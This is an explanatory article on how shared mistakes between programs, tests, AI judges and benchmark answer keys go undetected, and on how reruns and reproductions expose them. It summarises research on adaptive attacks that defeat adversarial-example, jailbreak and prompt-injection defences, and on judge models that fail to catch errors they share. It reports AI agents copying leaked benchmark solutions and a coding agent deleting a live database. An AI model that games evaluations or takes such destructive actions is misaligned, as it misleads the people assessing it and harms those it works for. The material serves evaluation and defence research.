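| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from the proof and tests together |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 98.1% |
| 5% | 94.5% |
| 10% (always false together) | 90% |

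In the last row, the tests add nothing to the proof. A team could easily end up near this row if it proved the program correct against its own specification and then took the expected test results from the same document. The two methods would look very different, but a mistake in the specification would undermine both.

One genuine failure refutes a proof that the program has no faults. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that the tests alone might still support a weaker claim. If the program fails once and handles 6,635 other demands correctly, a developer can be 99% confident that it fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000.

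Littlewood and Wright study the case in which the proof succeeds and the tests find no failures, because the British nuclear industry would not accept a system that had failed a test. They assume that a program always passes a proof against a wrong specification, and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure. The second assumption is close to what happens when the oracle and the program are based on the same misunderstanding, because the oracle then accepts exactly the outputs that it should reject. It may be too pessimistic in other cases, since a wrong oracle could also reject correct outputs.

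These assumptions explain how a long run of successful tests can *lower* confidence, as in the extreme case mentioned earlier. Suppose an assessor who has seen the proof wants to know whether the program fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. They think there is a 99% chance that the oracle is sound and the program meets this target, with a minor fault that makes it fail on 1 demand in 10,000. They think there is a 1% chance that the program misses the target and the oracle shares its mistake.

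The program then passes 20,000 tests. A program with the minor fault would have about a 13.5% chance of passing them all under a sound oracle, while a bad program with a broken oracle would be certain to pass. The assessor's confidence should therefore fall from 99% to about 93%. After 46,000 tests without a failure, confidence should be about 50%.

The fall is so large because the assessor left out two possibilities. If they had given a 50% chance to the program being perfect and 49% to it having the minor fault, their confidence would never have fallen below about 98%, however long the tests continued, because a perfect program would also pass them all. If they had also allowed that the program might be bad while the oracle was sound, the tests could have raised their confidence by ruling this out, since a sound oracle would detect a bad program's failures.

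Littlewood and Wright reach a similar conclusion about the oracle in their full model. If the proof is infallible when the specification is right, the remaining doubt depends on how likely the specification is to be wrong, and on how likely the oracle is to be wrong when the specification is wrong. Oracle errors when the specification is right don't affect this doubt, because the program is then perfect anyway. A team that derives its oracle from its own specification makes the second probability high. The team could lower it by asking other people to write the oracle from the original requirements, without showing them the specification.

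Other people may still make the same mistake. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of published measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light and the charge on the electron. For more than a century, physicists around the world overestimated the accuracy of their measurements, even though they could check one another's work.

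## Do an author's own tests and judges catch the author's mistakes?

A test catches a fault only if its input makes the program fail and its oracle marks the output as wrong. An author's misunderstanding can prevent either. If a reactor should shut down at 350 degrees or above, a programmer who thinks it should shut down only above 350 may never test exactly 350, or may test it and record "keep running" as the expected answer.

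Shimeall and Leveson (1991), in *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*, compared five ways of dealing with faults: voting among versions, checks that run inside the program, testing, step-by-step reading of the code, and automatic analysis of how the program uses its data. According to *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, a thesis on the same five techniques, the readers worked from code without comments, so they couldn't rely on the programmer's explanation of it.

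Knight and Leveson suggest, as an intuition, that people who construct test data are likely to make the same mistakes as the programmers. Other explanations are possible. A fault that rarely causes failures is hard to find no matter who writes the tests, and the acceptance tests in Hong Kong did expose many shared mistakes. Language models make their explanation easier to check, because researchers can control what the tester sees and compare each test's expected output with a correct program's output.

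### Tests written after faulty code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied models that test their own programs. The researchers had five models (Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) write ten solutions to each of a large set of Python tasks. For each task, they kept the faulty solution that failed the fewest of the benchmark's own tests.

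The same model then wrote tests in two settings, the conversation that already contained the faulty program and a new conversation that contained only the task description. A fault counted as detected if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's reference program. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone.

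The faulty code was a bigger problem than the conversation itself. When the researchers gave a model the description and the faulty code together in a new conversation, detection was still 13 percentage points lower on average than with the description alone. Removing the description and leaving the code lowered detection by only another 2 points.

Asking the models to reason first, or to check their tests afterwards, did not restore the fault detection they had lost. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when asked to check its work and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set detected more faults. Yet the tests from descriptions tended to include fewer inputs on which the faulty programs failed, so Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the difference lies in the expected outputs, although they did not check those directly.

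Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured separately how often test suites trigger a fault and how often they detect it. The researchers collected 6,066 faults from programs by the same five models, keeping only faults that fewer than a quarter of the available tests could expose. They then built suites from AI-written tests, adding tests until each suite covered as much of the program as the whole collection did. Depending on how coverage was measured, the suites contained a failing input for 32% to 39% of the faults, but they detected only 1% to 2% because the expected outputs were usually wrong. A developer could therefore truthfully report high coverage for a suite that detects almost none of these faults.

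Hamidi and colleagues then tried to correct the expected outputs. They kept the inputs that made the programs fail, hid the faulty code, and asked a model to work out each answer from the task description. The best result was for GPT-5-mini's faults on the BigCodeBench benchmark, where detection rose from 1% to 29%, although the test suites had contained failing inputs for 77% of those faults. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, detection stayed below 12%.

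These gains appeared only in suites chosen by mutation testing, which selects tests by whether they detect small artificial changes to a program. Suites chosen by the amount of code they ran showed no change. Hamidi and colleagues say this is because only the expected outputs had changed, but that was also true of the suites that improved. The 29% is therefore better read as the best case they found than as a general limit.

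### Seeing the code and sharing its author

A test can repeat a program's mistake in two ways. A tester who sees the code may assume that its behavior is correct. If the tester also wrote the code, they may misread the task the same way when writing the test, even without looking at the code again.

Konstantinou and colleagues had the same model write tests with and without seeing the code, which isolates the effect of seeing it. Hamidi and colleagues' correction step also tests the effect of hiding the code. Neither study compares a program's author with a different tester.

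Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, used faults made by human programmers, so the models writing the tests had not written the code. They took 318 methods (small units of code) from open-source Java projects, each in a buggy and a fixed version. Eleven models, two of them run both with and without extended reasoning, wrote tests after seeing one version or the other.

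Zhao and colleagues call a test "misguided" if it passes on the buggy version of a program and fails on the fixed one. In one example, a method should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters, even if the program stores them in different formats. The buggy version returned "not equal" whenever the formats differed, and a model that read that code wrote a test requiring that answer. Zhao and colleagues found that about 94% of the tests that pass on buggy code also pass on the fixed code. Earlier researchers had counted all of these tests as misguided.

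| What the model saw | Misguided tests | Tests that detected the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Buggy code | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Neither, only the surrounding code | 1.6% | 2.5% |

The gap between the first two rows overstates the harm done by buggy code, because the fixed code shows the models the right answer. The third row is a fairer comparison. Hiding the buggy code more than halved the share of misguided tests. It slightly reduced the share of tests that detected a fault, but those tests found faults in 55 of the 318 methods instead of 45, even though the models had no description of what the hidden method should do.

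Models that detected more faults when given fixed code also wrote more misguided tests when given buggy code, with a correlation of 0.72 between the two shares. A model that bases its tests closely on the code will also base them on the code's mistakes. Reasoning models wrote misguided tests more often than the others did (4.6% compared with 2.9%).

So seeing faulty code harms testing even when somebody else wrote the code. Nobody has measured the effect of shared authorship as cleanly. That would require hiding the code from two testers, the model that wrote it and a different model, and comparing the faults each catches. Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests based on descriptions missed 75% of the faults, but they had deliberately chosen faults that were hard to detect, so this figure doesn't show how much shared authorship matters.

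Voting among AI-written programs helped less when one model had written them all, which is indirect evidence that it matters who writes the tests. A tester from another developer should therefore catch some mistakes that the author would repeat, but how many depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

### How alike different models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When both models were wrong, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if each had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average pair agreed 42%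 of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

The baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true of exam questions. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions and not from anything the models have in common. This makes little difference to someone using one model to check another, because a mistake both models make will go undetected either way.

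Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models more likely to agree when both are wrong. On Helm, sharing a developer added only about 2 percentage points of agreement, and accuracy mattered much more. Their estimates imply that two models from different developers, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree about 74% of the time when both are wrong. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer added 7 points and sharing an architecture added 8, while the same increase in accuracy added about 5. Choosing a checker from another company helps, but the gain may be small if both models are among the best.

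Two models can score highly on this measure even if they are rarely wrong on the same question. If they shared only one mistake in a thousand questions and gave the same wrong answer to it, their agreement would be 100%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also counts how often mistakes coincide:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

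The observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer when each samples from its own probabilities for the options. The chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means complete agreement.

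Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), so they would agree on about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The 80% figure alone doesn't show that most of this agreement would be expected by chance.

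Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. On both benchmarks, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. These are correlations across existing models, so they don't show that making a model more capable would by itself make its mistakes more typical.

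Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for shared forecasting errors among three older models from different developers (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). The models gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and was 0.78 after he removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He concludes that the three models are in effect a single forecaster with some noise.

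That conclusion is too strong, because the same outcome enters both models' errors. Suppose 30% of questions turn out "yes", and two forecasters independently choose their probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.77. The models did much better than random guessing, so this doesn't fully explain Spiro's result, but the figure isn't the share of mistakes they have in common. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 points, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

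### When one model judges another

Developers often use one model to judge another's answers because human review is slow and expensive. The judge then serves as the test oracle, so it marks any mistake it shares with the model under test as correct.

Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions, and a weaker model is right on 60 and misses all 20 that the judge misses. If the two give the same wrong answer to 12 of those 20, the judge credits the weaker model with 72 correct answers. A stronger model that is right on 90 questions loses credit for 10 that only it got right and gains credit for perhaps 6 shared mistakes, so its score falls to 86. The real judges also overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones, and they overrated weaker models most when the judge and the model came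 from the same developer.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers on 8,707 questions, without access to the correct answers. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, however, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

The bias extended beyond model families. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for those models' accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Leaving the judge out of a leaderboard's rankings therefore doesn't remove the bias. Both studies used exam questions, so neither shows how often a judge and the model that wrote a dangerous reply both fail to notice the danger.

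A judge that works differently might do better. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give a probability for each permitted verdict without an explanation. The paper compared them with three ordinary language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five used rubrics, which are lists of marking criteria, to judge essays, chatbot replies and other texts that human raters had already judged.

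For each decision model, the researchers took the 12 most confident errors in each of seven sets of texts and checked how often the three language models gave the same wrong verdict. They based the expected figures on how often each language model gave that verdict on other texts with the same criterion and human rating.

| Decision model | Errors repeated by the language models | Expected if errors were independent |
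|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

Across all of Jev's errors, confident or not, the excess was smaller, between 9 and 34 percentage points depending on the set. Some of the errors may be defensible verdicts, since in the sets with several raters, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. But the language models also repeated errors on which the raters had been unanimous.

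These shared errors limited how much a second judge could improve accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated systems in which a decision model passes its uncertain verdicts to one of the three language models. The best of these systems was only 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even though the researchers had chosen the cut-off for "uncertain" in hindsight. Combining several judges' verdicts in a jury never produced a statistically significant improvement over the jury's best member. The combined systems often saved money, however, because the decision models were far cheaper than the language models.

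### Keeping the tests away from the code

Programmers who practise test-driven development write their tests before the program, so the program can't influence the tests. The experiments with AI-written code support this practice. The 25% detection rate in Konstantinou and colleagues' study came from models that had only the task description, and all five models did better this way than when they also saw the faulty code. On one benchmark, tests written from deliberately vague or incomplete descriptions still had a detection rate 11 to 14 percentage points higher than tests written from the full description and the faulty code.

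Code often exists without a written description of what it should do. For such code, Zhao and colleagues suggest having a model read it, describe what the method is meant to do, and then write tests from that description with the code hidden. A mistake in the code could carry over into the description, but this happened less often than one might fear. On average, the models found faults in 73 of the 318 methods, compared with 45 when they worked directly from the buggy code, and wrote misguided tests for 48 methods instead of 62. Giving them both the description and the code did not reduce misguided tests, so the code needs to be hidden. The approach produced about as many false alarms on correct code as ordinary test-writing did, which matters because a developer doesn't know in advance which code is faulty.

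Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, go further and use agreement between separately generated code and tests to decide which tests to keep. A model writes test scenarios from the task description, generates each expected output several times, and keeps the most common answer. It also writes several solutions to the task, questioning and revising each one. The system then runs every solution on every test and groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of tests passed by the square root of the number of solutions in the group. It then takes a solution from the highest-scoring group as the reference implementation and discards every test that this solution fails.

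To evaluate the filter, the researchers ran the tests on a correct program that the system had no access to, and counted a test as valid if the program passed it.

| Benchmark and model | Valid tests before the filter | Valid tests after | Share of valid tests kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard, GPT-5-mini | 72% | 86% | 95% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Qwen3-Coder | 76% | 91% | 91% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Gemma 3.3 | 51% | 90% | 90% |
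| LBPP, GPT-5-mini | 77% | 84% | 96% |
| LBPP, Qwen3-Coder | 73% | 88% | 93% |
| LBPP, Gemma 3.3 | 53% | 84% | 89% |

The proportion of code that the tests ran fell by at most 2 percentage points. The improvement is large for a method that needs no correct program, and it shows that agreement is informative when most mistakes are not shared. A model that invents a requirement in one test often does not build it into its solutions.

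But 9% to 16% of the surviving tests were still invalid. The chosen solution passes every surviving test, so on the invalid ones the code and the expected output are both wrong, yet a developer would see a program that passes its whole suite.

The filter also discarded 4% to 11% of the valid tests. A valid test can fail on the chosen solution only if the solution is wrong, so each discarded valid test had exposed a fault. A team using this method could keep that evidence by having a person check the disagreements against the original requirements before discarding any tests.

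## Do machine-learning evaluation results hold when another team runs them?

If a team's code and tests share a mistake, it may go unnoticed until someone else tests the same claim. Other researchers can check a published machine-learning evaluation in two ways. They can rerun it with the original code and data, or reproduce it by testing the same claim with at least some code or data of their own.

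A rerun shows whether the published procedure gives the published number, but it repeats any mistake in the procedure. PHYBench, a set of physics problems for language models, has a problem about the tension in a rope tied around three balls. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The answer key has √6P/18, which is the same quantity, but the grading program compared the written forms and gave the model zero. Rerunning the same program on that answer would give zero again. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the error by having physicists judge the answers.

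A reproduction can expose mistakes only in the parts it replaces. The physicists could catch a faulty grading program, but if they had trusted the answer key, they would have repeated any errors in it. Replacing the questions, unlike replacing the grading program, can show that a model had memorised the old ones.

Researchers use the words for these checks inconsistently. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Association for Computing Machinery, which uses "reproducibility" for what is called a rerun here and "replicability" for a check with completely independent materials.

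### Defences tested by their authors

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that someone has altered very slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers have published many defences against adversarial examples. They usually test their own defence by searching for altered images that still fool the model, and report how often the search fails.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-implemented nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading conference, and tested them under the conditions for which their authors had claimed protection. Seven failed, six of them completely. Models using those six classified between 0% and 9% of the altered images correctly, compared with 55% for the seventh.

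The developers' tests had missed this because the defences interfered with the search. The usual search adjusts an image step by step in the direction that most increases the model's error. The seven defences made that direction missing, random or misleading, so the search failed to find harmful alterations that still existed. The developers took the failed search as evidence of a robust model. Their tests had become something like Littlewood and Wright's broken oracle, which never reports a failure.

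A team can check for this problem without outside help. A search that may alter an image without limit should always fool the model, so one that fails must be faulty. Athalye and colleagues list several such warning signs. One of the two defences that survived came from a team that had checked for all of them.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, meaning tests designed to defeat that particular defence, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen of these defences, all from leading conferences, and found that all thirteen failed.

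Many of the defences' authors had reused a test that defeated an earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their tests were simpler than the original ones. They conclude that the problem was "methodological rather than technical". The code for all thirteen defences was published or available on request, so anyone could have rerun the original tests and would presumably have got the same reassuring results.

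Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random, but they made the choice before knowing the results. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein retested more than fifty defended models with a standard set of attacks and found lower robustness than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used stronger adaptive attacks to bypass defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in the material a model reads). *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes the same mistake in research on stopping models from leaking their training data. Developers changed their defences but kept testing them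 with the same attacks and settings, so the tests overstated how well the defences protected privacy.

Stronger attacks don't fix every evaluation of a defence. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines how many of the refusals credited to a guardrail, a safeguard added to a language model, are actually caused by it. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 dangerous requests by itself and 95 with a guardrail. If an evaluation reports only the 95, the guardrail gets credit for 90 refusals that would have happened without it.

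Some researchers think this literature is too hard on defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that an attack counts as a success if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to work across many models and attackers. That is a fair complaint about how the field rewards people, but a developer who claims that a system is safe is also making a broad claim, which one counterexample refutes. A defence that fails against its strongest attacker may still stop weaker ones, but most of the thirteen defences gave no measurable protection when Tramèr and colleagues tested them properly.

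### Graders and procedures

A fault in the evaluation can also make a model look worse than it is. Ansari and colleagues suspected this because physicists who used frontier models thought more highly of them than the benchmark scores suggested. They had faculty members and graduate researchers examine six physics benchmarks and decide whether the model, the grader or the question caused each apparent failure. They then repaired or removed the faulty questions and retested the models with a common grader.

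| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.6-Sol's score before | Score after | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 87 of 100 | 26.5% | 90.2% | Grader |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100 | 13.0% | 94.6% | Grader |
| UGPhysics | 82 of 100 | 83.0% | 92.1% | Questions and answer key |
| HLE-Physics | 116 of 202 | 47.3% | 78.7% | Questions and answer key |
| CMT-Benchmark | 49 of 50 | 61.0% | 87.2% | Questions and answer key |
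| CritPt | 54 of 70 | 32.3% | 87.5% | Evaluation procedure |

The two benchmarks with the largest errors both used fixed rules to compare expressions. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 46.5% under these rules, far ahead of GPT-5.6-Sol, but after the correction GPT-5.6-Sol was slightly ahead. The original grader had partly measured how closely each model's way of writing formulas matched the answer key's.

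CritPt is the best example of two teams getting different results from the same questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol on 70 challenges. Ansari and colleagues got 82.6% on 56 of them before changing the wording of any question. They had audited only the challenges for which they had the time and expertise, so their subset may have been easier, but that could explain at most about 8 percentage points of the gap. A score of 32.3% on 70 challenges is equivalent to about 22.6 correct answers, and even if all of those fell within the 56, the score on the subset would be only about 40%. The other 42 points must come from differences in how the two teams ran the model, graded its answers or decided what the right answers were.

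It is less clear which team was right. Ansari and colleagues couldn't see the official answers, so their experts worked out new ones. Comparing the two answer keys would show how much of the gap comes from differences between them, but nobody has published such a comparison.

The HLE-Physics result is less certain than it appears in the table. The experts reviewed only questions on which all of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts had been marked wrong, and they rejected 86 of 98. Dropping 86 questions on which a model scores nothing would by itself raise a score of 47% on 202 questions to about 82%, so the corrected score is reliable only to the extent that the experts' reasons for rejecting those questions were sound. This method also can't find questions where the model and the answer key share a mistake, because the model's answer is marked correct and nobody reviews it.

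The CMT-Benchmark result is more convincing because the experts kept 49 of its 50 questions, repairing 29 of them, and used the same grader before and after the repairs. The score still rose by 26 points.

### Answer keys that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of coding ability from its release in August 2024 until early 2026. It uses real problems from open-source Python projects. A model is given the description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. The project's developers wrote most of these tests to go with their own solution, so the tests can require details of that solution that aren't in the description.

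OpenAI had tried to remove such problems in 2024. Three experts separately reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 of those 500 that OpenAI's o3 model had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution would fail unless its author chose the same name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't specified in the description.

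These 82 problems are about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the flawed share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362. The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model had often failed, where flawed tests should be most common. Three reviewers per problem were supposed to look for this kind of flaw, and all 82 problems still passed, so adding reviewers evidently removes such flaws less reliably than it would if reviewers' mistakes were independent.

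OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200 broken tasks, and a group of engineers counted 249. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose description asked for one space while the hidden test expected two.

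This second audit also found errors that favoured the models. In some tasks, the tests checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

The benchmark's scores suggest that such errors mattered. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The engineers' higher count of broken tasks raises that minimum to 105. Some of those solutions may have been good, but the tests couldn't establish that. A score can therefore include both undeserved failures and undeserved passes, and correcting only the failures would make it too high.

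Experts can make mistakes even in answers they write specially for a benchmark. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists and gave them to five AI agents. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, at first appeared to get several problems wrong. The researchers consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems and found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

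As in back-to-back testing, errors were found only when answers disagreed, so nobody had a reason to re-examine an answer on which Astra and the physicist agreed. Two unrelated mistakes would rarely match, since the answers are specific numbers that are hard to guess. A shared mistake is a little more likely because some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their own problems. Chandra and colleagues mention this use of AI as a possible source of leaked answers, but it could also make the answer key less independent of the agents being tested.

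### Leaked answers

Leakage occurs when information about the test reaches the model before or during the test. It inflates scores, and a rerun usually won't reveal it, because the model has seen the same answers each time.

OpenAI began to suspect leakage in SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI then checked for leakage by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each could reproduce the developers' original solution, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some tasks.

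Leakage and flawed tests can reinforce each other. If a test accepts only solutions that use a particular name, a model that has seen the original solution will pass where an equally able model will fail. The benchmark then measures exposure to the answers as well as skill, and OpenAI concluded that recent gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected that exposure.

The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied correct solutions from the projects' stored history during the test. Replacing it with another test raised the score of OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of an Anthropic agent at 73. A customer who used the old index to choose between the two agents would have been partly comparing how much each one looked up answers.

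New, unpublished questions are the most direct way to test for leakage. TheoPhysEval used such questions and also ran every agent without web search. Astra's score fell only from 49 to 46, so its results didn't depend much on looking things up. Chandra and colleagues still can't completely rule out that some answers had leaked.

### Studies that nobody can rerun

Rerunning an experiment is the easier check, but it is often impossible. Angermeir and colleagues looked at 85 papers with language model experiments from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Thirty-five had no published code or data, and another 15 had material too incomplete to use.

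The researchers then tried to rerun 18 studies that used OpenAI's models and seemed to include everything needed. Only five would run. The others had problems such as missing scripts, incompatible software libraries and models that OpenAI had since retired. The researchers ran each of the five up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study, and calculated the range in which 95% of results should fall. They could not fully confirm the results of any of the five, though two held up in part.

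| Result | Reported | 95% range in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Successful translations from Python to other languages | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% |
| Successful translations from Go to other languages | 85.5% | 50.1–54.5% |
| Score for summaries of Java code, using a new method | 17.0 | 19.0–19.6 |
| Precision in detecting security flaws, one type of prompt | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% |

The last row counts as a successful rerun only because the results varied so much. If repeated runs of the same experiment can give anything from 53% to 81%, the original 75.2% was not a precise measurement. The study in the third row had proposed a new way to have models summarise code, as an improvement on an older method. In the reruns, the new method remained slightly ahead for Java but fell behind for Python and PHP, which changed the conclusion as well as the numbers.

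These reruns mostly measured the condition of the published material, so they don't show that the original authors made mistakes. The translation study hadn't specified which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. They also decided not to ask any of the original authors for help, because they wanted to know whether the published material was enough. But a reader who can't obtain the original model can't find out whether the reported 79.9% was ever correct.

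Official approval of a paper's code and data didn't help much. The ACM awards a badge when reviewers judge them fit for reuse. Sixteen of the 85 papers had this badge, but a year later eight of those didn't meet its requirements, and they may never have met them.

Publishing the code is not always enough either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems that carry out research with AI or other automation. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to repeat a run for only 38%. Safety research may be no better, since only one of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot met his standard for transparency.

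### When the reproduction is at fault

If a second team gets a different result, the second team may have made the mistake. A paper never describes everything its authors did, so anyone working from it has to fill gaps and may do so incorrectly.

Recent work shows that how well AI agents reproduce research depends on which agent does it. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) gave agents published papers with one figure removed and asked them to recreate it by running the experiment, scaled down to fit within an hour. They trained an agent called Faraday to do this and compared it with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On papers from fields Faraday had not trained on, a language model judged its work better than that of both other agents on 60% of tasks.

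In one task, the original experiment tested whether a language model reviews papers more accurately if it reflects on its own reviews. Faraday followed the paper's method of five rounds of reflection, and accuracy improved. A GPT-5.5 agent used a single round of criticism, and accuracy hardly changed. Someone who saw only the agent's attempt might conclude that the original finding was false.

A careless reproduction can also appear to confirm a result. Another paper claimed that an agent could learn skills in a game and apply them to new tasks. Claude's best attempt to reproduce this gave the agent ready-made skills, including some that solved the new tasks, so it never tested whether the agent could learn them. A figure produced this way would match the original whether or not the claim was true.

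People also disagree about what counts as a good reproduction. When human experts ranked the same attempts, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.30, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The language model judge's rankings correlated even less with the experts' rankings, at 0.19. Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which two automated judges disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks is probably higher.

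In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce harms by AI agents that had been reported in the news, and investigated how often a failed reproduction can be made to work. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent deleted a company's live database, reportedly because the agent's development work used the same database. The researchers built an offline copy of the situation and a second copy in which the database was not shared, then ran agents in both to see whether the deletion happened only in the first.

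They made 108 such reproductions and tried each with five current models. In 51, no model caused the reported harm. The researchers had AI agents read the records of these failures to find out why, and eventually got the harm to occur in 39 of the 51. In 23 of the 39, they left the reproduction unchanged and used older or weaker models. These incidents may well have happened as reported, and current models had stopped making the mistake. In only 16 did the harm occur after the researchers changed the reproduction, such as by giving the agent more time or adding a product detail that the report had left out. In the remaining 12, the harm never occurred.

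The 16 could overstate how many failures were the reproducers' fault. The researchers kept making changes until the harm occurred or they ran out of changes consistent with the report, and they counted a single harmful run as success, so they had several opportunities to succeed by chance. But they also made every change to the comparison copy, and in five of the reworked cases that copy produced no harm in 100 runs, so the successes weren't all due to chance.

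In a smaller test that better measures how much the reproducer matters, the researchers had a different AI model rebuild 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions. The two sets produced harm at almost the same overall rate, but for 5 of the 11 incidents they disagreed on whether the incident could be repeated. An average over many reproductions may therefore be much more trustworthy than any one of them.

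A failed reproduction can be evidence that a report is false, although Wang and colleagues say that it does not show this. Suppose that a reproduction fails 90% of the time when the claim is false, and that reproducers' mistakes make it fail 30% of the time when the claim is true. A failure is then three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. If more careful work reduces the 30% to 10%, a failure is nine times as likely if the claim is false.

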